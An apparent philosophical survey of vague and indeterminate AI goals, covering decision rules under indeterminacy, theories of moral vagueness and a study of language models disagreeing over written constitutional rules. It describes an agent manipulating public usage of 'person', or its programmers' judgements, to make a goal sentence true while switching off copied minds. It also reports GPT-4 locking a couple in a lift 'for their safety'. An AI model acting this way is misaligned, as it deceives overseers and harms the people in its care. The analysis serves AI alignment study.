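The record keeps answers consistent without changing the overall odds. Williams shows this with a row of colour patches, and the same reasoning applies to embryos. Suppose 99 borderline embryos run from most to least developed, with 100 equally weighted places to draw the boundary of "person". If we ask a randomizing agent about the 91st embryo on its own, it has a 9 in 100 chance of saying "person". If we instead ask about each embryo in turn and the agent has already said "person" 90 times, only ten boundaries remain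 possible. The 91st embryo is a person on nine of them, so the chance is now 9 in 10. The agent had only a 1 in 10 chance of getting that far, so the overall chance is still 9 in 100.

Elga then raised a harder case. Suppose the broker pays Alpha a few dollars, worth 1, to put off the decision for five minutes. Waiting seems an obvious gain, since Alpha can still do either thing afterwards. But Alpha knows that the later choice will be random, so the expected utilities are as follows:

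| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Reject now | +10 | −90 |
| Wait, then choose at random | +56 | −94 |

Waiting isn't best on either reading, so Caprice forbids it, even though waiting and then investing would be worth 101 on the first reading and waiting and then rejecting would be worth −89 on the second.

Williams offers two main solutions. The first treats the record as mere bookkeeping. Alpha remains unsure who Omega is, but each reading comes with a plan that covers every possible situation. An act is permissible if it belongs to the plan for some live reading. Both plans begin with waiting, so Alpha waits. The drawback is that Alpha's act no longer follows from an ordinary calculation about the available options.

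On the second, which Williams finds attractive but controversial, Alpha really does make up Alpha's mind. Investing involves forming the groundless belief that Omega is Alpha. Williams also assumes that Alpha expects to act rationally in future. On the reading where Omega is Alpha, Alpha is therefore certain of investing later, so waiting is worth 101. On the other reading, Alpha is certain of rejecting, so waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now best on both readings. The drawback is that Alpha's degree of belief in investing later is 1 on one reading and 0 on the other, even though Alpha knows that the chance is one half.

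Tossing a coin to decide has the same payoffs as waiting did in the table, and neither of Williams's remedies makes it permissible. Alpha may choose at random but may not let a coin decide, which seems odd because the outcomes have the same chances either way. Williams explains this by saying that someone who chooses takes a side and is then bound by it, whereas someone who tosses a coin stays neutral and could still accept the refund later. For a machine whose random choices all come from a random-number generator, the difference is probably whether the program records the result as a commitment.

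Elga had already objected to remedies like these. If acting narrows your beliefs, putting on a rain poncho should make you more confident that it will rain, even though wearing one is no evidence of rain. This objection is weaker when the matter is indeterminate, because there is no hidden fact about Omega that Alpha lacks evidence for.

Elga's objection to plans and records applies more directly. In his example, Sally cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused bet A and is now considering bet B. In another, she is considering B but was never offered A. Taking B has the same consequences in both situations, and so does refusing it, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in one but not in the other.

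### Judging each moment separately

Someone who accepts that argument about Sally but not Elga's demand for precise probabilities can say that an agent's past choices do not constrain what it may rationally choose now. Moss defends a view of this kind in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* (2015). On such a view, the rationality of an act depends only on the agent's state of mind at the time. Alpha may invest, later see the matter differently and accept the refund, without being irrational at either time.

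The view doesn't have to explain why a record should bind an agent that doesn't care about keeping it. But it leaves the loss of 5 in place, which implies that a series of rational acts can make an agent worse off on every reading. That may be tolerable for a person, who can change their mind about a hard question for no clear reason. Programmers have less reason to tolerate it, because they can predict that a broker or another machine will look for such patterns and exploit them, and they can build in a record whether or not rationality requires one.

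### A borderline promise

Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, asks what morality requires when the relevant facts are indeterminate. In the paper's example, you said something to Mary at a drunken party about voting for her as party president. You remember your exact words, but they were a borderline case of a promise. You have since learned that Fred has much better policies. Assuming people must always keep their promises, you ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised, which doesn't help you decide. Williams sorts the possible advice into three families and picks the most promising member of each.

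The first family of approaches treats the case as ordinary uncertainty, so you should do here whatever you should do when you can't remember whether you made a promise. Epistemicism, the view that there is a hidden answer, supports this approach. But Williamson explains our ignorance of the answer by saying that slight changes in how people use a word would move its boundary, and Williams doubts that this is true of "permissible". If people on a planet like Earth applied that word by Kant's standards, while people on Earth applied it by the consequences of acts, visitors would think the two peoples disagreed about what is permissible, not that they meant different things by the word.

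Williams therefore prefers a theory he developed with Elizabeth Barnes, in the version that Barnes and Ross Cameron applied to unsettled statements about the future. On this theory, the world itself is unsettled, and we are uncertain about it in the ordinary way. Alpha could then maximise expected utility, but would still need some reason to be more than 10% confident of surviving.

The second family changes the theory of truth. Williams's example is a bower bird that values only blue things. It can peck right to create one blue object, or left to create two objects of the same borderline blue. If the value of an outcome is the number of blue things in it, it is indeterminate which is better. But suppose the value is the number of things of which it is *true* that they are blue:

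| Theory of borderline cases | Value added by pecking right | Value added by pecking left |
|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 1 | 0 |
| Both true and false | 1 | 2 |
| True to degree 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| True to degree 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The indeterminacy disappears, but what the bird should do now depends on a theory of truth. Programmers who write "true" into a goal have decided how much borderline cases count, though they may think they have only tidied its wording.

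This device doesn't remove every hard case, so these theories also need a rule for acts that are borderline permissible. Suppose you have promised the bird something blue, and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. You should obviously bring the spoon. Williams argues that this is hard to explain on theories where borderline statements are neither true nor false, or both true and false, because the most usable rules available on those theories also permit the fork.

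Theories of degrees do better, because an agent can choose the act that is permissible to the highest degree. Williams considers this the best option in the second family, but he grants that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, choosing the act most likely to be right, is known to lead to bad choices. Switching off the copied minds, for example, could be permissible on most readings and still kill seven persons on the rest.

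The third family of views lets agents make up their own minds. An act is permissible, in the sense that matters for advice, unless it is determinately wrong. Williams defends this with a case in which it is indeterminate whether you promised to vote for Mary. Anyone who criticised you for voting for her would have to say that you made no promise, which takes one side of an indeterminate question. A critic who stays neutral on that question therefore cannot criticise your vote.

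On this definition, bringing the fork is permissible too. Williams answers that a moral agent will still bring the spoon, because that is the only reliable way to do the right thing. Caprice needs a similar addition. In the earlier choice between harming r and harming q, harming r is better on one reading and the two acts tie on the others. Because of those ties, Caprice permits harming q. Before applying Caprice, an agent should therefore rule out any act that is worse than another on at least one reading and better on none.

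Immunity from neutral criticism is also a rather weak standard for a machine. If the machine switches off the copies, its programmers can't condemn it without first deciding that the copies were persons, but they may decide that once they see what it has done.

### Agents that change their own objectives

These rules all assume that the agent can tell when its readings disagree. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise hard choices like the earlier one between two charities. Wang calls this the Identification Problem.

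Such agents usually combine their objectives in one of two ways. The first gives each objective a weight and adds up the weighted scores. Planning software for self-driving cars, for example, scores each path this way for safety, comfort and progress. Any two options then get comparable scores, so no choice can be hard. The second, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another. Researchers have used it to compare rules for allocating donated livers, where sharing organs over a wider area is fairer to sicker patients but increases transport time.

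Pareto optimisation keeps too many options. If one option prevents the Holocaust and the other provides a piece of cake, it keeps both, because the second scores higher on cake. It also can't distinguish a hard choice from a tie.

A set of admissible readings can distinguish hard choices from both easy choices and ties. Preventing the Holocaust is better on every admissible weighting of the objectives, so that choice is easy. In a tie, the options score the same on every weighting. In a hard choice, such as Wang's example of a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, different weightings rank the options differently. Wang takes no position on whether such cases are a kind of vagueness, but an agent can use the test either way. Wang also explores an ensemble as a possible solution. The argument about optimisers, Wang concedes, doesn't apply directly to large language models, which can describe a choice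 as hard.

An agent that recognises a hard choice still needs a way to resolve it. Wang thinks people often do this by deliberating until they form a preference, without learning anything new. An AI agent could do something comparable only by modifying its own objectives. Wang argues that AI agents lack the autonomy to do this and so can only pick arbitrarily, and that the trade-offs in giving them that autonomy are far from clear.

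For an agent with a vague goal, the smallest such modification is to delete a reading, which is close to what Williams calls making up one's mind. Suppose the agent switches off the seven copies after a random choice, and then permanently deletes the reading on which every copy is a person. Because of that one random choice, it will treat the next seven copies, or the next seven million, as at most one person. Programmers could prevent this by making the record of live readings expire after a series of linked choices. They would then have to decide when a series ends, because if Alpha's record expires before the broker comes back, Alpha can again invest, cancel and lose 5.

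## What decides which translations are admissible, 2014 to 2026

An agent needs a starting list of readings before it can delete any or record which are still live. In the case of the seven copied minds, the list had three readings: every copy is a person, exact duplicates together make one person, and only beings with human bodies are persons. That list needs a justification, and De Blanc's requirements for a translation don't provide one, because they concern only how well two models of the world fit together.

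Philosophers who study vague moral words also ask what fixes the range of exact meanings such a word could have. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, surveys the possible explanations. One starts from natural kinds, categories that exist whatever people think of them. If orangutans are such a kind, then on a theory called reference magnetism, the word "orangutan" refers to that kind as long as people's usage comes close to it. If the kind has an exact boundary, the word has a single correct reading, which we may never discover. But Dougherty imagines Jasmine, an ape from whom all living orangutans descend and whose genes differ slightly from theirs. If a category that includes her and one that excludes her are equally natural, "orangutan" has two admissible readings instead of one.

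"Person" might work like this if persons form a natural kind. If they don't, the readings have to come from something else, and the obvious candidate is how people use the word.

### The way people use the word

If vagueness comes from unsettled usage, an agent could list the admissible translations of "person" by studying speech and keeping every translation that fits what speakers say.

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that moral words can't work this way, at least for a moral realist. In the paper's example, Cheryl and her partner would have to miss a holiday if her pregnancy continued, and they agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible", and they find that this usage fits only those exact meanings on which the abortion is permissible.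 If small changes in usage can change what "permissible" refers to, they have answered their moral question, even though they seem to have learned only about a word.

An agent with survey data on "person" would be in the same position. If most people wouldn't call a copied mind a person, that is a fact about English, and it is hard to see how it could settle whether it is acceptable to switch one off.

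Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, defends a supervaluationist version of the usage view, on which the reference of a moral word can shift over time. Wen takes the mechanism from Gareth Evans's theory of names. Speakers attach descriptions to a word, and its reference changes when enough of the dominant descriptions change. For example, "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island, allegedly because Marco Polo misunderstood a report.

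Wen answers the anthropologist by denying that usage is enough to fix reference. Speakers contribute to what "permissible" refers to without determining it, just as people contribute to global warming without controlling how far the temperature rises. Cheryl's data therefore couldn't have settled what the word refers to. This removes her certainty but probably not the oddity, because even if the anthropologist came back with all the other facts about how the word got its reference, Cheryl would still have learned only about a word, unless some of those facts were moral.

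Wen's account also leaves unclear whose precisifications count. One of Wen's precisifications of "permissible" comes from a philosopher who supports abortion and another from an activist who opposes it. Wen also treats "Aborting at one day is permissible" as super-true, but many anti-abortion activists would define the word so that it excludes even abortion at one day. So either the statement isn't super-true, or something besides speakers' choices determines which precisifications are admissible.

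The account also allows the descriptions associated with a word to fit nothing. In Evans's example, villagers use the name "Goldilocks" for a girl but sometimes mistake her twin sister for her, and their mixed descriptions may end up fitting neither. Wen accepts that this could happen to a moral word and treats the result as an ordinary truth-value gap. This is worse for an agent than for a philosopher, because an agent that looked for readings to match the descriptions would find none. A careless test for super-truth would then approve every plan, since there would be no reading on which a plan failed.

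### The job the word does

*Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness* (Sud 2019) keeps the vagueness in language but gives usage a smaller role. Like Williams, Sud thinks that people who blamed others for what they called "wrong", but applied the word a little more leniently than we do, would still disagree with us. If they used "bald" more leniently, they would just mean something slightly different by it. Sud calls words like "wrong" stable and says "being a person" is plausibly stable too.

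The explanation is conceptual role semantics, the theory that a word refers to whatever makes the central inferences with it most rational. For "wrong", a central inference goes from "that act is wrong" to blaming whoever did it. The reference doesn't depend on which acts people call wrong, so lenient usage can't change it.

The word can still be vague in two ways. Several exact properties may tie, because blaming people for acts with one is just as rational as blaming them for acts with another. It may also be vague which property makes the inference most rational, since "blame" and "rational" are themselves vague.

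Sud doesn't work out the central inferences for "person". One candidate is the inference from "this is a person" to needing a very good reason before killing it. That inference alone would favour narrow readings, because it is perfectly rational when applied to a schoolteacher and riskier when applied to doubtful cases. The role must also include the opposite inference, from "this is not a person" to taking less care. If the copies have experiences and plans, this second inference is a bad one under the reading that only beings with human bodies are persons. The reading that exact duplicates together make one person may survive the test, because it is unclear what anyone loses when one of seven identical minds stops.

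To apply this test, the agent has to judge how it would be rational to treat the copies, which is most of what it hoped to learn from the word. The list of admissible translations is also vague if it depends on the vague word "rational".

### The moral facts

Schoenfield concludes that moral realists should locate moral vagueness in the world. A realist here is someone who thinks that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties belong to the basic structure of the world, however people think or talk. Vagueness is in the world if it would remain for speakers who knew everything and whose language had exactly the words needed to describe that basic structure. The argument works by elimination:

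1. If the vagueness comes only from language, what "permissible" refers to either shifts with small changes in usage or stays the same.
2. If it shifts, Cheryl could settle her moral question with survey data, and she can't.
3. If it stays the same although the word is vague, then even ideal speakers couldn't make the word exact, so some of the vagueness is in the world.
4. If the vagueness is ignorance of a hidden boundary, something must explain why nobody can find the boundary, and the available explanations don't suit moral truths.
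5. So moral vagueness, if there is any, is in the world.

Schoenfield supports the fourth step by rejecting three explanations. Williamson's relies on shifting reference. In Roy Sorensen's, nothing in the world makes borderline truths true. That might explain our ignorance of truths that could have been otherwise, but moral truths are supposed to be necessary. In the third, something like a lottery decides which exact property a vague word refers to. Cheryl could then resolve her dilemma by learning the lottery's result, which is no better than resolving it with a survey.

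Sud rejects the third step. If we introduced the words "elecuark" and "quarton", and stipulated only that one of them means "electron" and the other "quark", many statements with these words would be indeterminate, but that wouldn't make physics vague. Similarly, "wrong" could be vague even if a perfectly exact language, with a separate word for each of many slightly different moral properties, could describe the moral world completely. This would hold even if nobody could learn that language. The view requires us to believe in all those properties, which Sud admits we may not find attractive.

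Schoenfield does not directly defend the idea of vagueness in the world, and allows that readers who find it incoherent may prefer to give up moral realism or the claim that morality is vague.

If the conclusion is right, moral facts decide which readings of a moral word are admissible, and an agent needs moral knowledge to list them. But "person" may not be a moral word. Dougherty considers a nineteen-week embryo, which is a borderline case both of a person and of something it is permissible to destroy. The first fact may not explain the second, because, as Dougherty points out, people's conventions for "person" have no obvious bearing on "permissible". The embryo resembles a single cell in some important ways and a newborn child in others, and this could explain each fact separately.

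The link is much clearer if what is permissible depends on a text. If a law forbids destroying any fetus that is a person, then vagueness in "person" makes what the law permits vague. An agent's written goal is also such a text. So how people use "person" can be relevant to what the programmers told the agent to do, even if it has no bearing on what the agent ought to do.

### What inquiry could settle

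Expressivists hold that moral statements primarily express practical attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe moral facts, so their account of moral vagueness can't start from a range of exact properties that "wrong" might refer to. Gamester's *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness* (2025) starts from inquiry instead. On his view, thinking that a moral question is indeterminate means thinking that the non-moral facts don't warrant an answer either way.

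People inquire, in Gamester's sense, by improving their moral outlook by their own standards, for instance by becoming better informed or more consistent. A judgement is stable if no further improvement would overturn it. A moral statement is determinately true if it is the only stable verdict each reasonable inquirer can reach. A question is indeterminate if inquirers never reach a stable verdict, or if two reasonable inquirers can reach opposite ones.

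Gamester uses this account to recover precisifications, which are those that respect the determinate cases and the penumbral connections. If "person" is treated as a moral word, this might work as follows for the four beings p, q, r and s. One reasonable inquirer stably judges that only p is a person, another stably judges that p, q and r are, and there are no other reasonable inquirers. Then q and r are both borderline. If the only penumbral connection is that a more developed being is a person whenever a less developed one is, the reading {p, q} is also admissible, although neither inquirer accepts it.

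But both inquirers agree that q is a person if and only if r is. If this agreement also counts as a penumbral connection, {p, q} is inadmissible. The agent's choice between harming q and harming r depends on whether {p, q} is admissible. If it is, harming r is better on some readings and worse on none. If it isn't, the two acts are equally bad on every reading.

Gamester deliberately leaves open which outlooks are reasonable. He suggests that if the account seems to make too many questions indeterminate, we can count fewer outlooks as reasonable. An agent's programmers would therefore have to decide how strict to be about which outlooks count.

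### Strict and lax standards

The accounts can produce different lists of admissible translations for the same goal. The table uses the earlier choice between plan A, which switches off all seven copies, and plan B, which injures one technician. The entries in the middle column are guesses about the result each standard would give.

| What decides admissibility | Readings of "person" it might admit | Better plan |
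|---|---|---|
| Current usage | all three | unsettled |
| The word's role in reasoning | every copy counts; duplicates count as one | B |
| Moral facts, if every copy matters | every copy counts | B |
| Moral facts, if only beings with human bodies matter | only human bodies count | A |
| Inquiry, with many outlooks counted as reasonable | all three | unsettled |
| Inquiry, with few outlooks counted as reasonable | perhaps only one | A or B |

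Whether the agent switches off seven minds can therefore depend on a dispute about what gives words their meaning. The agent can use Fine's boundaries to represent its doubt about which list is right, but it needs some other way to decide which lists to consider.

A strict standard may exclude a reading that matters. If a machine had been built on a slaveholding society's usage, slaves would not have counted as persons under any of its readings, so it would have had no warning of its mistake.

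A lax standard for admitting readings causes trouble in cases that ought to be easy. Suppose the agent admits a reading, held by only a few people, on which every running program is a person. It must either close a hundred idle text editors or injure a technician. On every other reading, closing the editors harms nobody and is clearly better, but on this one it harms a hundred persons and is worse. It is therefore no longer super-true that closing the editors is better. Caprice, the rule that permits any act that is best on some reading, now permits injuring the technician, and an agent that compares worst cases must do so.

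Admitting more readings can remove super-truths but never add any, so with enough eccentric readings an agent would be left with little beyond logic and penumbral connections. Programmers could reduce the harm from a bad choice of readings by keeping two lists, one strict and one lax. The agent would act on the strict list and consult someone whenever the lax list gave a different result. An eccentric reading would then lead to a question rather than an injury, but only when the decision can wait.

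### Goals about sentences and goals about things

Williams's bower bird could value blue things, or it could value things for which the sentence "this is blue" is true. Wanting something to be so is different from wanting a sentence about it to be true, and the difference becomes dangerous if usage decides which readings are admissible.

Suppose the programmers tell the agent to make the sentence "No person was harmed" true. The agent could protect persons. It could also persuade everyone to use "person" only for beings with human bodies, until no other reading fitted usage. It could then switch off the copies, which lack human bodies, and the sentence would be super-true.

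An agent whose goal is that no person be harmed would gain nothing from this campaign. An example from Schoenfield shows why. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. Suppose our community agrees that it is impermissible for him to look away for 50 seconds, while the people of an otherwise similar community, Liberal, call this "permissible". If reference shifts with usage, a father in Liberal who says "It is permissible to look away for 50 seconds" speaks truly. But a moral realist who accepts this must add that the father's looking away is still impermissible. Liberal's usage changes what the word refers to without making the child any safer.

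How easily an agent could cheat on a goal about a sentence depends on what decides admissibility. On Sud's theory, the agent would have to change what people infer from the word "person", perhaps by convincing them that persons deserve no special protection. Changing which beings people call persons wouldn't help. If moral facts decide admissibility, no change in speech would help. On Gamester's account, brainwashing the inquirers wouldn't count, because inquiry has to improve people's outlooks by their own standards. An agent might still try to influence whom its programmers regard as reasonable.

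The programmers could also stipulate that "person" means whatever it meant on the day they wrote the goal. This would defeat the campaign, but it would make that day's mistakes permanent, and usage on that day didn't settle the status of the copies. They might instead accept later changes in usage only if the agent had no part in them, which would be hard to check once the agent was talking to many people.

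### Model readers of written rules

Developers can easily give a model something close to a goal about a sentence by accident. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model picks which of two responses better fits a written principle. Its choices are used to train a second model, which learns to satisfy the first model's interpretation of the principle.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied how much such readings vary. In its introductory example, the language model GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. During a virus lockdown, a couple asked to go to the lobby. The model locked them in the lift to keep them safe, and later released them because further confinement might do more harm.

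The main study used 56 rules of the form "Your response must…", adapted from Anthropic's published principles. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about recognising universal equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

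He and colleagues took the five rules with the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations. The models judged each conversation without guidance and then under each of twelve strategies that courts use to interpret statutes. For example, a strategy that keeps narrowly to the text might count only physical injury as harm, while one that reads the text broadly in light of its purpose might also include emotional harm and damage to reputation. Disagreement was at or near its highest without guidance, though for some rules only a few strategies reduced it.

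The team also tried rewriting the rules. One model simulated twelve readers, each following a different strategy, while a smaller model searched for wording they would agree on. The table gives the readers' average disagreement on the best rewrites, from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split).

| Rule | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
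| Respect privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The original torture rule told the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the revised one forbids it to promote or condone torture. (The paper's discussion swaps the two versions.) A response unrelated to torture, such as a soup recipe, neither opposes nor promotes it. Much of the disagreement may therefore have been about whether silence complies with the rule, and the revision removed that disagreement by requiring less. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements need not match what a rule's writers intended.

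### Whether divergence is evidence

He et al. count a strategy of interpretation as reasonable if it relies on the text, has legal or practical support and leads to coherent reasoning, which is a fairly lax standard of admissibility. They say that they chose their twelve strategies ad hoc, so the models' verdicts may not be a representative sample of the admissible readings.

Disagreement can also come from mistakes. Suppose every case has a clear answer, and each of the five models independently gets 13% of them wrong. The panel will then disagree in about half of all cases. For it to disagree in 85% of cases, each model would have to be wrong about a third of the time. Mistakes are therefore a less likely explanation for the two most disputed rules.

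The tests with guidance help separate the two causes. If a split disappears when all five models follow the same strategy, the models had probably been interpreting the rule differently. If it remains, the models may be making mistakes, or the strategy may not settle the case.

Even a real difference of reading matters differently on each account of admissibility. On Wen's account, divergence among competent speakers is part of what makes a word vague, though it is debatable whether language models are speakers in the relevant sense. On Sud's account, divergence has no effect on the word's reference, however long it lasts. For a realist like the one Schoenfield describes, it could at most be testimony about the moral facts, and philosophers disagree about how much weight moral testimony deserves. On Gamester's account, it matters only if it would survive further inquiry by reasonable people,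 which a single round of yes-or-no judgements can't show.

Agreement among models is weak evidence too. Models trained on much the same text may share a reading because they inherited the same omissions from it, just as speakers in a slaveholding society might all have left slaves out of "person". A panel of models is more useful for finding disputed cases than for deciding them. The programmers can then check whether each disagreement was about the facts, the scope of the rule or the meaning of the word. Only disagreement about the word's meaning gives them a reason to consider adding a reading to the agent's list.
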